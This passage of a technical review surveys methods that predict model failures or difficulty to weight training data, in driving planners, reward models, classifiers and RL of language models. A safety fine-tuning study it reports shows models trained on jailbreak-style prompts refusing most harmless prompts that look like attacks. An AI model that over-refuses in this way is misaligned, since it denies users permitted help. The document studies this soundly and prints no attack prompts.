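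All 100 networks read features from the same language model, which could cause the similarity that Gleave and Irving suspected. But each network also includes a random component that stays fixed during training, which helps keep their predictions different. If the results hold with real people, a useful ensemble may not need separately pretrained language models.

Asghari and colleagues used the uncertain pairs to improve the reward model, then trained the language model partly on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. This may explain why their results differ from those of Melikidze and colleagues, who trained their language model directly on whichever pairs the rule had chosen. A comparison between two answers of nearly equal quality can teach a reward model something new but do little to improve a language model's writing.

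Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, explain why close comparisons can be valuable for a reward model and why the size of its uncertainty is the wrong guide. Suppose the model estimates that the difference in reward between two answers lies between 0.5 and 2.5. The range is wide, but the first answer is better anywhere in it, so another label is unlikely to change the verdict. If the range is −0.2 to 0.3, it is much narrower, but either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun therefore rank comparisons by

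remaining uncertainty = half the width of the range − |estimated difference|

which is −0.5 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

They prove that this can save many labels. In their example, d independent comparisons all have a clear winner except one, where the difference is a small number ε. Choosing by width takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof assumes that the aim is to get every comparison right, however close. A developer who cares mainly about telling good answers from bad ones may gain little from settling near-ties.

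Better uncertainty estimates might make these methods more reliable. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty and found that none was consistently best. The size of the underlying language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The paper did not test whether better estimates lead to better choices of what to label.

### When flagged answers are worth buying

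The driving expert's answers contained more information than a human preference does. A steering angle specifies exactly what the network should do in a frame, and Zhang and Cho's expert program would give the same angle every time. A comparison records only which of two answers one person preferred. If 55% of people prefer answer A, a single label has a 45% chance of favoring B, and it typically takes almost 400 labels for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split.

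Random choice also wastes more labels in driving than in reward modeling. The driving network already steered within the threshold on almost four-fifths of the initial frames, so most random labels would have confirmed its steering. Gleave and Irving's reward model still disagreed with 38% of the human labels after training on the full dataset. Random comparisons therefore turned up plenty of disagreements, although many were probably noise that no selection method could make useful for training.

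The predictors also differed. SafeDAgger's safety network learned from cases where the driving network had deviated from the expert, and INSIGHT learned from records of when a robot had needed help. The preference-learning methods relied on disagreement, variation in answers, or predicted differences in reward, and none trained a predictor on the reward model's known mistakes. The failures of these methods are evidence against using uncertainty in place of a failure predictor, but they don't show that a trained predictor would also fail.

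## Giving predicted failures more weight in the training data

If a company's test fleet has already recorded an expert driving through a flagged situation, the company doesn't need to ask an expert what to do there. The company may have far more of these recordings than it needs, and it then uses the flags to set how often the main model trains on each one. A false flag does little harm, since the model only trains more often on an example with a correct answer. The approach can still fail if the model trains too little on ordinary examples, or if the flagged examples have wrong labels.

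### Waymo's difficulty model

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, tested this approach at Waymo, a self-driving car company. They had over 14,000 hours of recorded driving, cut into more than 5 million ten-second segments. Most of the driving was uneventful, and in about half of a random sample of segments, the recording car was the only road user moving.

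Their failure predictor, or "difficulty model", was trained on tests of other planners. Waymo routinely replays recorded segments in a simulator with an experimental planner in control. These tests supplied 5,600 examples in which the planner was at fault for a collision or near-miss, and 80,000 in which it was not. The predictor takes a summary of a segment, including the road layout and the movements of all road users, and scores how likely an at-fault collision or near-miss is. Because collisions were so rare, the researchers kept only a small fraction of the safe segments, so the scores can rank segments but are not probabilities.

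They then applied the predictor unchanged to the training data of a new planner, which learned by imitating the recorded driving. Like the predictor that Uesato and colleagues trained on weaker agents, this predictor had no examples of the finished main model failing. They sorted the segments into ten equal groups by score and varied how often the planner trained on each group. In the table, failures include collisions, leaving the road and leaving the planned route. Route progress is the distance driven as a share of the recorded car's distance. Each row shows the average of ten training runs, tested on 20,000 ordinary segments.

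| Training data | Share from the hardest tenth | Collisions | All failures | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 10% | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Weighted tenth, gradual schedule | 10%, rising to 36% | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Weighted tenth, fixed weights | 57% | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Hardest tenth only | 100% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
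| Hardest hundredth only | 100% | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79.4% |
| Easiest tenth only | 0% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |

Weighting the training data by predicted difficulty cut collisions by about a fifth, whereas training on ten times as much random data made no measurable difference. The overall failure rate fell from 3.28% to 2.92%. That drop is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. Among the versions that did not shrink the dataset further, the three that drew most heavily on hard segments performed too similarly to rank reliably.

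Heavy weighting made the planner better on hard segments but no better, or worse, on easy ones. The versions trained with fixed weights or only on the hardest tenth of the data failed least often on the hardest segments, but they left the route or the road more often on easy ones. Adding the easiest tenth lowered the overall failure rate to 2.94%, but this used twice as much data.

The researchers also tried choosing among the ten groups by the planner's own recent loss. One such version failed on 2.88% of segments, about the same as the gradual schedule. When they reduced each example's effect on training to cancel out the extra sampling, the rate rose to 3.93%. Showing hard segments more often did not help on its own, so the benefit seems to come from giving them more influence over what the planner learns.

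The developer may not need a failure predictor to find these segments. Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule for removing nearly empty roads might also work, but they did not test one. Some of the safety gain may come from the planner driving less far. On busier segments where other cars reacted to the planner, fixed weights cut failures from 3.05% to 2.13%, but route progress fell from 84.6% to 75.5%.

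How far a developer can concentrate on hard cases also depends on the training method. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used the same difficulty model to train several kinds of planner, and all of them did best with the hardest tenth of the data. With only the hardest hundredth, plain imitation did much worse, but a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning did not. A planner trained only by imitation has to infer good driving from examples, so it needs many ordinary ones. The combined method also received a reward that penalised getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road.

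### Refitting the predictor to the current planner

A predictor fitted to other driving planners can miss weaknesses specific to a new one, so Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, refitted theirs in every round of training. Their planner learned by reinforcement learning on a simulated straight highway, where up to four other cars tried to make it crash. In each of ten rounds, the researchers tested the planner on 4,096 random scenarios from a library of 65,494 and fitted the predictor to the results. They then used the predictor to estimate the chance of a crash in every scenario in the library, drew 128 with probability proportional to that estimate, and trained the planner on those.

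The table gives success rates over the whole library, averaged over five runs.

| Training scenarios | All scenarios | Scenarios failed before training | Scenarios passed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | | |
| Random | 75.4% | 55.5% | 87.4% |
| Known failures only | 77.5% | 60.3% | 87.9% |
| Weighted by predicted failure | 79.8% | 62.3% | 90.3% |

The predictor's advantage over random choice is fairly convincing, but its advantage over training on known failures is only 2.2 points and could be due to chance. Six variants of the method, which changed details such as the amount of exploration, scored between 76.1% and 78.8%.

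A separate experiment shows more directly that refitting can find a planner's particular weaknesses. Niu and colleagues made a trained planner less aware of cars ahead on its left. Cars in that position then appeared in 27.9% of the selected scenarios, compared with 17.2% for the intact planner. But they never compared their method with an otherwise identical one that kept the first predictor throughout. In the closest comparison, which used the first predictor's scores to divide training into five stages, the planner succeeded in only 73.0% of scenarios, but the different training schedule may explain the low success rate.

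### When a high loss means a wrong label

Both driving predictors score a situation without seeing the correct response. When every example has a label, a developer can skip the prediction and measure the main model's loss directly. This finds the model's real errors, but also errors in the labels.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and a model answers 95% of all the examples correctly. Its answers will differ from the labels on about 45 of the 900 correctly labelled examples and nearly all of the 100 mislabelled ones, so about two-thirds of its apparent failures are label errors. If the model's accuracy improves to 99%, that share rises to more than nine-tenths. Giving these mislabelled examples more weight trains the model to give wrong answers.

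Random outcomes cause a similar problem even when every label is correct. Suppose an event happens 30% of the time and the model correctly predicts 0.3. Its loss is higher on the examples where the event happened. If the developer doubles the weight of those examples, the prediction that minimises the loss rises from the correct 0.3 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.46. A failure predictor that sees only the input avoids this bias, because it gives identical inputs the same score whatever their labels.

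Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) measured how much wrong labels harm training on high-loss examples in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*. At each step, they drew a large random batch and trained an image classifier only on the 10% of examples with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, this gave a final accuracy of 90%, compared with 87% for choosing examples at random. After they randomly changed 10% of the labels, random choice still reached 85%, but choosing by loss reached only 28%.

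### Upweighting a first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used errors to find whole groups of examples that a model handles badly. They train a first model for a limited time and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model with a larger weight λ on those examples:

L = λ × (total loss on the listed examples) + (total loss on the rest)

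One of the datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can do well on average by relying on the background. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the first model's errors, a share 16 times as large. That model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land.

The next table shows accuracy on the worst group and on average. The column for known groups gives results for a method that was given the group of every training example.

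| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Worst group, known groups | Average, ordinary training | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Hair colour | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| Relation between two sentences | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| Toxic comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

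Accuracy in the worst group rises substantially, but average accuracy falls somewhat. A flag that identifies the right groups can be good enough for training even if it doesn't identify which of their members the model gets wrong. When Liu and colleagues replaced each flagged bird photograph with a random one from the same group, accuracy in the worst group fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%.

The method still requires someone to know which groups matter, because Liu and colleagues chose λ and the other settings using a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group was 62.5% for birds and 40.6% for hair colour, below ordinary training in the table. The validation set can be small, at least for birds, where 119 photographs were enough.

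The first model also has to stop training early, or it may memorise the data and leave no errors to list, the same shortage that limited ConfidNet. Updating the list more often did not help. When the researchers recomputed it from the second model's errors, accuracy in the worst group fell to 77.1% with updates every 10 passes through the bird data and 72.1% with updates every 20, but was 88.6% with updates every 50. They do not know why. Frequent updates worked well for Niu and colleagues, but their predictor learned from fresh simulator runs, while this list depends on errors in data the model is already fitting.

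Just Train Twice cannot distinguish a neglected group from a set of wrongly labelled examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled examples, and proposes a harder test in which up to 60% of the labels in the small groups are wrong. A trusted set of examples with clean labels and group labels can help. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a set to guide the weights of the other training examples. The method's accuracy on the worst group fell only slightly when up to 40% of those other examples had wrong labels, and almost all the mislabelled examples from small groups got weights near zero.

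### An adversary that sees only simple patterns

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, trained a second network, the adversary, to put weight where the main model's loss is high. The adversary reads an example's features and label and outputs a number f between 0 and 1. The example's weight is

λᵢ = 1 + n fᵢ / (f₁ + … + fₙ)

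where n is the number of examples. If f is 0.9 for a tenth of the examples and 0.1 for the rest, the weights are 6 and about 1.6. The main model adjusts to lower the weighted loss while the adversary adjusts to raise it.

The adversary is deliberately simple. In the experiments it was linear, so it could raise the weight of a region of the data but could not easily pick out scattered mislabeled examples. Lahoti and colleagues took this idea from work on multicalibration, which limits its groups in the same way.

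Lahoti and colleagues tested the method without giving it people's race or sex, then measured AUROC in each group. The lowest AUROC of any group rose from 0.867 to 0.881 when predicting income and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school data, but fell from 0.674 to 0.658 when predicting whether people would reoffend. They suspect that noisy labels were partly to blame for the drop. The groups were also harder to infer from the other features in that dataset, which would make it harder for the adversary to target them.

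A simple adversary limits the damage from wrong labels but doesn't prevent it. When Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the income data, their method got worse. With up to 20% of labels wrong, it did about as well as a method that focuses on the highest-loss examples, but above 20%, that method got worse much faster. The adversary also gave high weights to all high earners, including those the main model classified correctly. High earners were only 23% of the data, so some of the benefit may have come from balancing the two classes.

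### Subtracting the loss that training can't remove

Mindermann and colleagues' own method, RHO-LOSS, compares the main model with a second model trained only on held-out data. It selects the examples with the highest

reducible loss = main model's loss − held-out model's loss

If a label is wrong, the held-out model can't predict it either, so the two losses largely cancel. Take two photographs:

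| | Probability of the label, main model | Loss | Probability of the label, held-out model | Loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt labelled "dress" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 3.22 | −0.22 |
| Unfamiliar style of dress, labelled "dress" | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.25 |

Choosing by loss alone would select the mislabelled shirt, while RHO-LOSS selects the dress. The subtraction serves the same purpose as ranking inputs by the gap between predicted loss and the self-estimate. But RHO-LOSS needs the label of every candidate, so it can't choose which unlabelled inputs to send to a judge.

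With 10% wrong labels, RHO-LOSS reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100, compared with 85% and 50% for random choice. On Clothing-1M, a million clothing images from the web with many wrong labels, it matched the accuracy of random choice in 18 times fewer training steps on average, and its final accuracy was two points higher. The saving in computation was smaller because the main model has to score ten candidates for each one it trains on. For one network, RHO-LOSS used 2.7 times less computation, including the computation for training the held-out model. The method can work with a poor held-out model, such as the one for Clothing-1M, which was only 62% accurate.

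The method is less suitable for rare failures. If the held-out data contain nothing like a dangerous situation, both models may have a loss of 3.0 on an example of it, so the reducible loss is zero, as it would be for a wrong label. Mindermann and colleagues count this as an advantage because unusual examples contribute little to average performance. A developer worried about rare accidents would want these examples to get more weight, and could try to do this by including many similar cases in the held-out data. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly suggests hand-picking the held-out set from the domain that matters.

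### Do the gains persist in language models?

Loss is an even less specific signal for text. *DomainPilot* (2026) lists four reasons why a sample might have a high loss: it is new to the model, it is noisy, its subject is hard, or it is short. Weighting by loss is still attractive because it adds almost no overhead, even in very large training runs.

RHO-1, a successor to RHO-LOSS, applies the subtraction to individual tokens. It uses a reference model trained on high-quality text and selects the tokens on which the main model's loss most exceeds the reference model's (*ssToken*, 2025). *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026) tested RHO-1 by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B for mathematics.

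| Tokens used in training | Mathematics | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 45.5% |
| All | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| Random selection | 11.3% | 45.3% |
| RHO-1 | 14.7% | 44.9% |

The model learned more mathematics with RHO-1 than with random selection, but less than with training on every token. RHO-1's advantage over full training was that the model kept more of its general ability, but random selection preserved that ability just as well.

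Selecting whole examples by difficulty has produced larger gains in translation. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) replaced easy training examples with hard ones while keeping the total the same. The share of terms translated correctly rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% with only hard ones, and making a quarter of the examples hard produced 71% of that gain. Overall translation quality did not fall. All the examples had passed the same quality checks, which probably removed many of the bad labels that make difficulty misleading. A random sample already contained many hard examples and came closer to the best result than training with none, so the 11-point gain overstates the advantage over ordinary practice.

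Safety training shows what can happen when hard examples all call for the same response. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 harmful prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, so they could measure each prompt's failure rate directly instead of predicting it. They kept the prompts that produced both harmful and safe answers, then fine-tuned the model on safe answers to either the hardest half or a random half. In some runs they added an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, paired with helpful answers. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B.

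| Training prompts | Harmful answers to attacks | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like attacks | Refusals of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Without harmless prompts in the training data, the model learned to refuse almost anything that looked like an attack, whichever half it trained on. Adding harmless prompts prevented much of this over-refusal. In the runs that included them, training on the hardest half led to fewer harmful answers than training on the random half, but many more refusals of harmless prompts that looked like attacks. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The hard prompts may therefore have made the model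 more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Results also conflict on whether to include the very hardest examples. In reinforcement learning, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, got the largest gains from the hardest tenth of examples, while *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on fairly hard problems when its training left out the hardest ones. In supervised fine-tuning, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that examples of intermediate difficulty worked best, and that their difficulty relative to the base model's ability mattered most. Easy examples also stopped helping sooner as the dataset grew, which favours harder ones when labelled data are plentiful.

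## Predicted reward in the reinforcement learning of language models

Waymo's planner could learn from its hardest driving segments because each recording showed a correct response to copy. Reinforcement learning provides only a reward, so a language model has to produce a good answer before training can make that answer more likely. It seldom produces one on the prompts where it fails most. Methods that predict reward for this kind of training therefore mostly select prompts the model gets right about half the time.

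### Learning from differences within a group

A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each prompt several times, often eight, and a judge gives each answer a reward r. For mathematics the judge is usually a program that gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each answer then gets an advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

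Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two answers out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

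For a prompt with success rate p, all n tries agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | Chance that all 8 tries agree | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 0.010 |
| 5% | 66.3% | 0.048 |
| 20% | 16.8% | 0.160 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.250 |
| 95% | 66.3% | 0.048 |

The variance in the last column is p(1 − p). Since the reward r is 0 or 1, r² equals r, so both have an average of p. The variance is the average of r² minus the square of the average of r, which is p − p². It is largest at p = 0.5, where its slope, 1 − 2p, is zero.

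The variance also sets the size of the expected update. Let G₊ be the average parameter change that makes a right answer more likely, and G₋ the same for a wrong answer. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, right answers occur with probability p and contribute (1 − p)G₊, while wrong answers occur with probability 1 − p and contribute −pG₋. The sum is

p(1 − p)(G₊ − G₋)

Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the effect slightly. With groups of eight, a prompt the model answers correctly 5% of the time then produces about a quarter of the expected update of one it answers correctly 50% of the time, if right and wrong answers differ from each other equally in both cases.

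Experiments support the target of 0.5. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with predicted success rates near a target of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The 50% target gave the highest test accuracy. With the 90% target, the model improved fastest at first but soon levelled off, and the 10% target did worst throughout. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, also found prompts of intermediate difficulty the most useful.

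But p(1 − p) does not show whether training can raise the success rate p. A model predicting fair coin tosses would stay at 50% accuracy however long it trained, and a method that favours tasks with p near 0.5 would keep selecting them. This issue mostly does not arise for problems with a checkable answer.

Dynamic sampling finds prompts of medium difficulty without a predictor. It runs the model on extra prompts and discards those whose answers all receive the same reward. This works well, but in the studies below it required two to four times as many answers as ordinary training. The predictors are meant to select similar prompts without the extra answers.

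### A running estimate for each prompt

The simplest predictor keeps a separate record for each prompt. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, introduced a method of this kind called MoPPS. It stores two numbers per prompt, α and β, which start at 1 and act as counts of successes and failures. After k tries with s successes, they become

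α ← λα + (1 − λ) + s

β ← λβ + (1 − λ) + k − s

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of older results. With λ = 0.5, a prompt with two successes in eight tries gets α = 3 and β = 7, an estimated success rate of 30%. If the model later succeeds in six of eight tries, the estimate rises to 8/14, or 57%. Without this reduction, it would be 50%.

To choose a batch, MoPPS draws a random success rate for each candidate prompt from the beta distribution with that prompt's α and β, then selects the prompts whose draws are closest to 0.5. Draws vary widely for prompts with few results, so MoPPS sometimes selects these prompts. *CurES* (2025) keeps a similar record and also uses it to decide how many tries each prompt gets.

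The rank correlation between MoPPS's predictions and the observed success rates rose during training and settled above 0.5. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics averaged 51.8% on five benchmarks with MoPPS and 48.6% with uniform sampling, using 737,000 answers in each case. Dynamic sampling reached 52.0% but needed 2.9 million answers. The gain over uniform sampling may be unusually large, because the uniform run's performance collapsed during training. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, training was up to 1.8 times faster with MoPPS than with uniform sampling.

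A separate record for each prompt is useful only if the model returns to that prompt. DeepScaleR, another mathematics dataset, has 40,315 problems, so a single pass in batches of 256 takes about 157 steps. Until the model has tried a problem, MoPPS has only its starting guess for that problem.

### Sharing what the predictor learns

Qu, Wang and colleagues, who also developed MoPPS, addressed this with GPS in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026). GPS uses one small network, with 20 million parameters, to predict the success rate for every prompt. The network's inputs are an embedding of the prompt's text and a summary of how the main model did on the most recent batch.

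After each training step, GPS updates the network on the new results. The network learns to reproduce the batch's success rates from the prompts and a summary of that batch. It also learns to predict that summary from the previous batch, because GPS must choose the next prompts before it has any results on them. For a fixed main model, estimates based only on the similarity of the prompts' text correlated weakly with success rates, at about 0.2. GPS's predictions had a consistently higher rank correlation with success rates than MoPPS's predictions, which were of little use on large datasets.

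GPS selects prompts with predicted success near 0.5, and also favours prompts that differ from each other and from the last batch. Removing this preference for variety substantially reduced performance, so predictions of difficulty can't fully explain its results.

Prompt curriculum learning (PCL), the method of Gao and colleagues, uses a language model as the predictor. This "value model" reads the prompt and outputs the expected reward V. An unofficial summary, Papernotes' *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, gives the loss as

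L = sum over prompts of (V − average reward of the answers)²

PCL computes this loss on answers that the main model has to write for training anyway. According to Papernotes, the predictions are about as accurate as an estimate from three real tries per prompt. Such an estimate is rough, with a standard error of 29 percentage points when p is 50%, but the predictions are accurate enough to avoid many of the prompts on which all tries would agree. Compared with running the main model, PCL found prompts of intermediate difficulty 12.1 times faster on one dataset and 16.9 times faster on another. These figures cover only prompt selection, so the saving in total training time is much smaller.

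The developers of GPS compared the methods on DeepScaleR. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and the total training time.

| Selection | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Hours | Accuracy, 7B model | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 54.9% | 16 | 65.5% | 40 |
| MoPPS | 55.4% | 17 | 65.9% | 42 |
| PCL | 55.8% | 17 | 66.5% | 50 |
| GPS | 56.5% | 16 | 67.4% | 49 |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5% | 30 | 67.0% | 77 |

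GPS matched dynamic sampling in much less time, but its lead over uniform sampling was less than two points. On Countdown the lead was larger, at 4.1 and 5.7 points. GPS trained 1.4 to 2.0 times faster than uniform sampling, measured in steps. The saving in hours was smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model, because the selected prompts had longer answers, which made each step slower.

### A success estimate from the training loss

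Kim and colleagues obtained a predictor from a number that some training methods already learn. Their method, PACED-RL, trains the model to match a target distribution, in which right answers are more likely than before but still varied. The target multiplies the old model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where β is a small constant, set to 0.05. A partition function Z then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Z is too expensive to compute, so a small network learns it for each prompt by minimising

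L = [log Z + log(new probability / old probability) − r/β]²

on answers from the old model. For a squared loss, the best log Z is the average of the remaining terms. The average of r/β is p/β, and the average of the log ratio is −D, where D is a measure of how far the model has moved since it wrote the answers (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). So log Z = p/β + D, which gives

p = β log Z − βD

Because the model changes so little in one step, βD stayed below 0.004, and β log Z alone is a good estimate of the success rate.

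Calling this quantity a partition function is slightly misleading. The true partition function would be 1 − p + p·exp(1/β), and β times its logarithm is 0.97 at p = 50% and 0.85 at p = 5%, both far from p. The learned Z works as a predictor because the model never gets close to the target in a single step. In effect, the network fits the average reward, as PCL's value model does.

The network has three layers and takes fixed embeddings of the prompts as input. Scoring the whole dataset took about a tenth of a second or less, while each training step lasted at least five minutes. The success rate in training followed whichever target the researchers set, which is good evidence that the estimates work. On one coding benchmark, PACED-RL matched uniform GRPO's best accuracy in 49% of the time uniform GRPO took, and on another in 67%.

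Prompt selection accounts for only part of PACED-RL's advantage. On mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.1% with PACED-RL, compared with 29.1% with uniform GRPO and 30.4% with MoPPS. PACED-RL also trains again on stored correct answers, choosing prompts for which its estimate was furthest off. Without that step, the model averaged 30.2%, about the same as with MoPPS.

### Estimates that follow the model

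Old answers can be informative about a changed model if the predictor reweights them. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, store past answers to each prompt with their rewards and the probability the model gave each answer when it wrote it. The weight w of an answer is its probability under the current model divided by its original probability, within limits. The estimated failure rate is

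sum of w(1 − r) / sum of w

Suppose the model once gave one right answer and three wrong ones to a prompt. If the right answer is now four times as likely and each wrong answer is half as likely, the estimated success rate is 4/(4 + 1.5), or 73%, instead of 25%. For a prompt with no stored answers, DARE starts from the failure rates of similar prompts in a reference set of 256.

Zhou and colleagues measured each estimator's average error against the success rate on eight fresh tries. Repeating the eight tries changed the success rate by about 0.17 on average, so no estimator could be expected to do much better than that. DARE's estimator came close to that figure, while every earlier estimator they tested, including MoPPS's, was off by more than 0.25 on average.

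A predictor can have an error of that size and still achieve a good rank correlation. The error matters more when the target is a success rate of 0.5 than when a developer takes the top of a ranking, because finding prompts near 0.5 requires some calibration as well as a good ranking. For example, a predictor that halves every success rate still ranks the prompts perfectly, but the prompts it places at 0.5 are those the model always gets right, so the model learns nothing from them.

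Yet better estimates did not produce a better final model. When Zhou and colleagues used each estimator only to select prompts with estimates near 0.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 67.9% to 69.8% of 500 mathematics problems. DARE's estimator gave 69.8%, MoPPS's 69.7%, and random selection 67.4%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points. Selection mostly helped the model learn faster. The complete DARE method, which also trains differently on easy and hard prompts, reached 72.6%.

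### Errors that change the advantages

Work on language agents also suggests that the most accurate predictor isn't always the most useful. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to buy products in WebShop, an online shopping benchmark. To save time, the agents practised in a world model, a second language model that writes the shop's pages and decides whether a purchase met the request. The world model marked 4.4% to 14.0% of attempts wrongly. Replaying an attempt in the real benchmark gives the correct mark, but the researchers limited this to four of the 16 groups in each update.

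Mao and colleagues chose the groups with a text classifier that takes little compute to run. It reads a finished attempt in the world model and estimates the chance that the same actions would really succeed, so it judges attempts rather than predicting their outcomes in advance. They drew possible true outcomes from the classifier's probabilities and checked the groups whose advantages would change most on average. These are not always the groups likely to contain the most errors. If the world model marks all eight attempts in a group as successes when all eight were failures, correcting the marks leaves every advantage at zero.

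The table shows success rates for agents that had already practised in the world model for 75 updates.

| Groups checked | 200 test tasks | 500 development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| Most likely errors | 59.5% | 58.2% |
| Largest expected change in advantages | 61.0% | 62.0% |

In three further pairs of runs that started from scratch, choosing by expected change beat random checks by an average of 2.5 points on the test tasks and 3.0 on the development tasks. It beat checking likely errors by 3.0 and 4.9 points, respectively. However, in a comparison that the researchers had fixed in advance, using 500 fresh tasks and a different learning method, it scored 66.4% and random checks scored 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

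A neural predictor was 17 percentage points more accurate than the text classifier, but the agent trained with it had a lower success rate on the development tasks, 54.6% compared with 61.4% for the agent trained with the classifier. Each agent was trained only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### The worst inputs and the most instructive ones

Safety researchers look for the inputs on which a model behaves worst, while efficient training uses inputs on which the model has a moderate success rate. MoPPS adapts an earlier method that forecast an agent's losses to make the agent robust, but it uses the forecasts to save computation.

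The two aims lead to the same choice of prompts when a model rarely fails. As long as every failure rate is below 50%, a higher failure rate also means a higher p(1 − p). If a chatbot's failure rates range from 0 to 5%, ranking prompts by predicted failure rate gives the same order as ranking them by how close that rate is to 50%.

When a model fails on most tries, choosing inputs by failure rate conflicts with choosing them by how much the model can learn from them. An attack that gets a harmful answer 99% of the time is worse than one that works half the time, but 92% of its groups of eight sampled answers contain no good answer to reinforce. A developer who prioritizes inputs with a predicted success rate near 50% would leave that attack until last. The hardest examples in a dataset can still be a good choice. The hardest tenth of an easy dataset may have success rates near 50%, which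 could be why some studies of reinforcement learning got their best results from the hardest tenth.

Severity also causes conflict, because p(1 − p) gives every failure the same weight. Giving a catastrophe a much lower reward doesn't necessarily help. In a group with seven rewards of 0 and one of −1,000, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as a bad reward of −1 would. To make severe failures count for more, a developer has to leave out the division or select the relevant prompts more often.

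*Manifold Bandits* (2026) makes the related point that the most productive prompts for training may not be those closest to the situations the developer cares about. A predictor of improvement might be easier to reconcile with safety than a predictor of success, because a developer could multiply the expected improvement on a prompt by the harm that improvement would prevent. *Actor-Curator* (2026) trains a selector to favour problems that improve the model and reports better results than PCL and uniform sampling, but it does not weight problems by harm.

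### Prompts that never succeed

According to *Progressive Mastery* (2025), the conventional response to extremely hard examples is to leave them out of training. This can be a sensible way to delay training on them. Kim and colleagues found that as their model improved, it became able to solve problems that had been too hard, and their method automatically moved on to harder problems. But some prompts may remain too hard, and the developer may not want to wait if a failure is dangerous.

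More tries help little when the model almost never succeeds. Going from 8 to 16 tries lowers the chance that every try fails from 66% to 44% when the success rate is 5%, but only from 99.2% to 98.4% when it is 0.1%.

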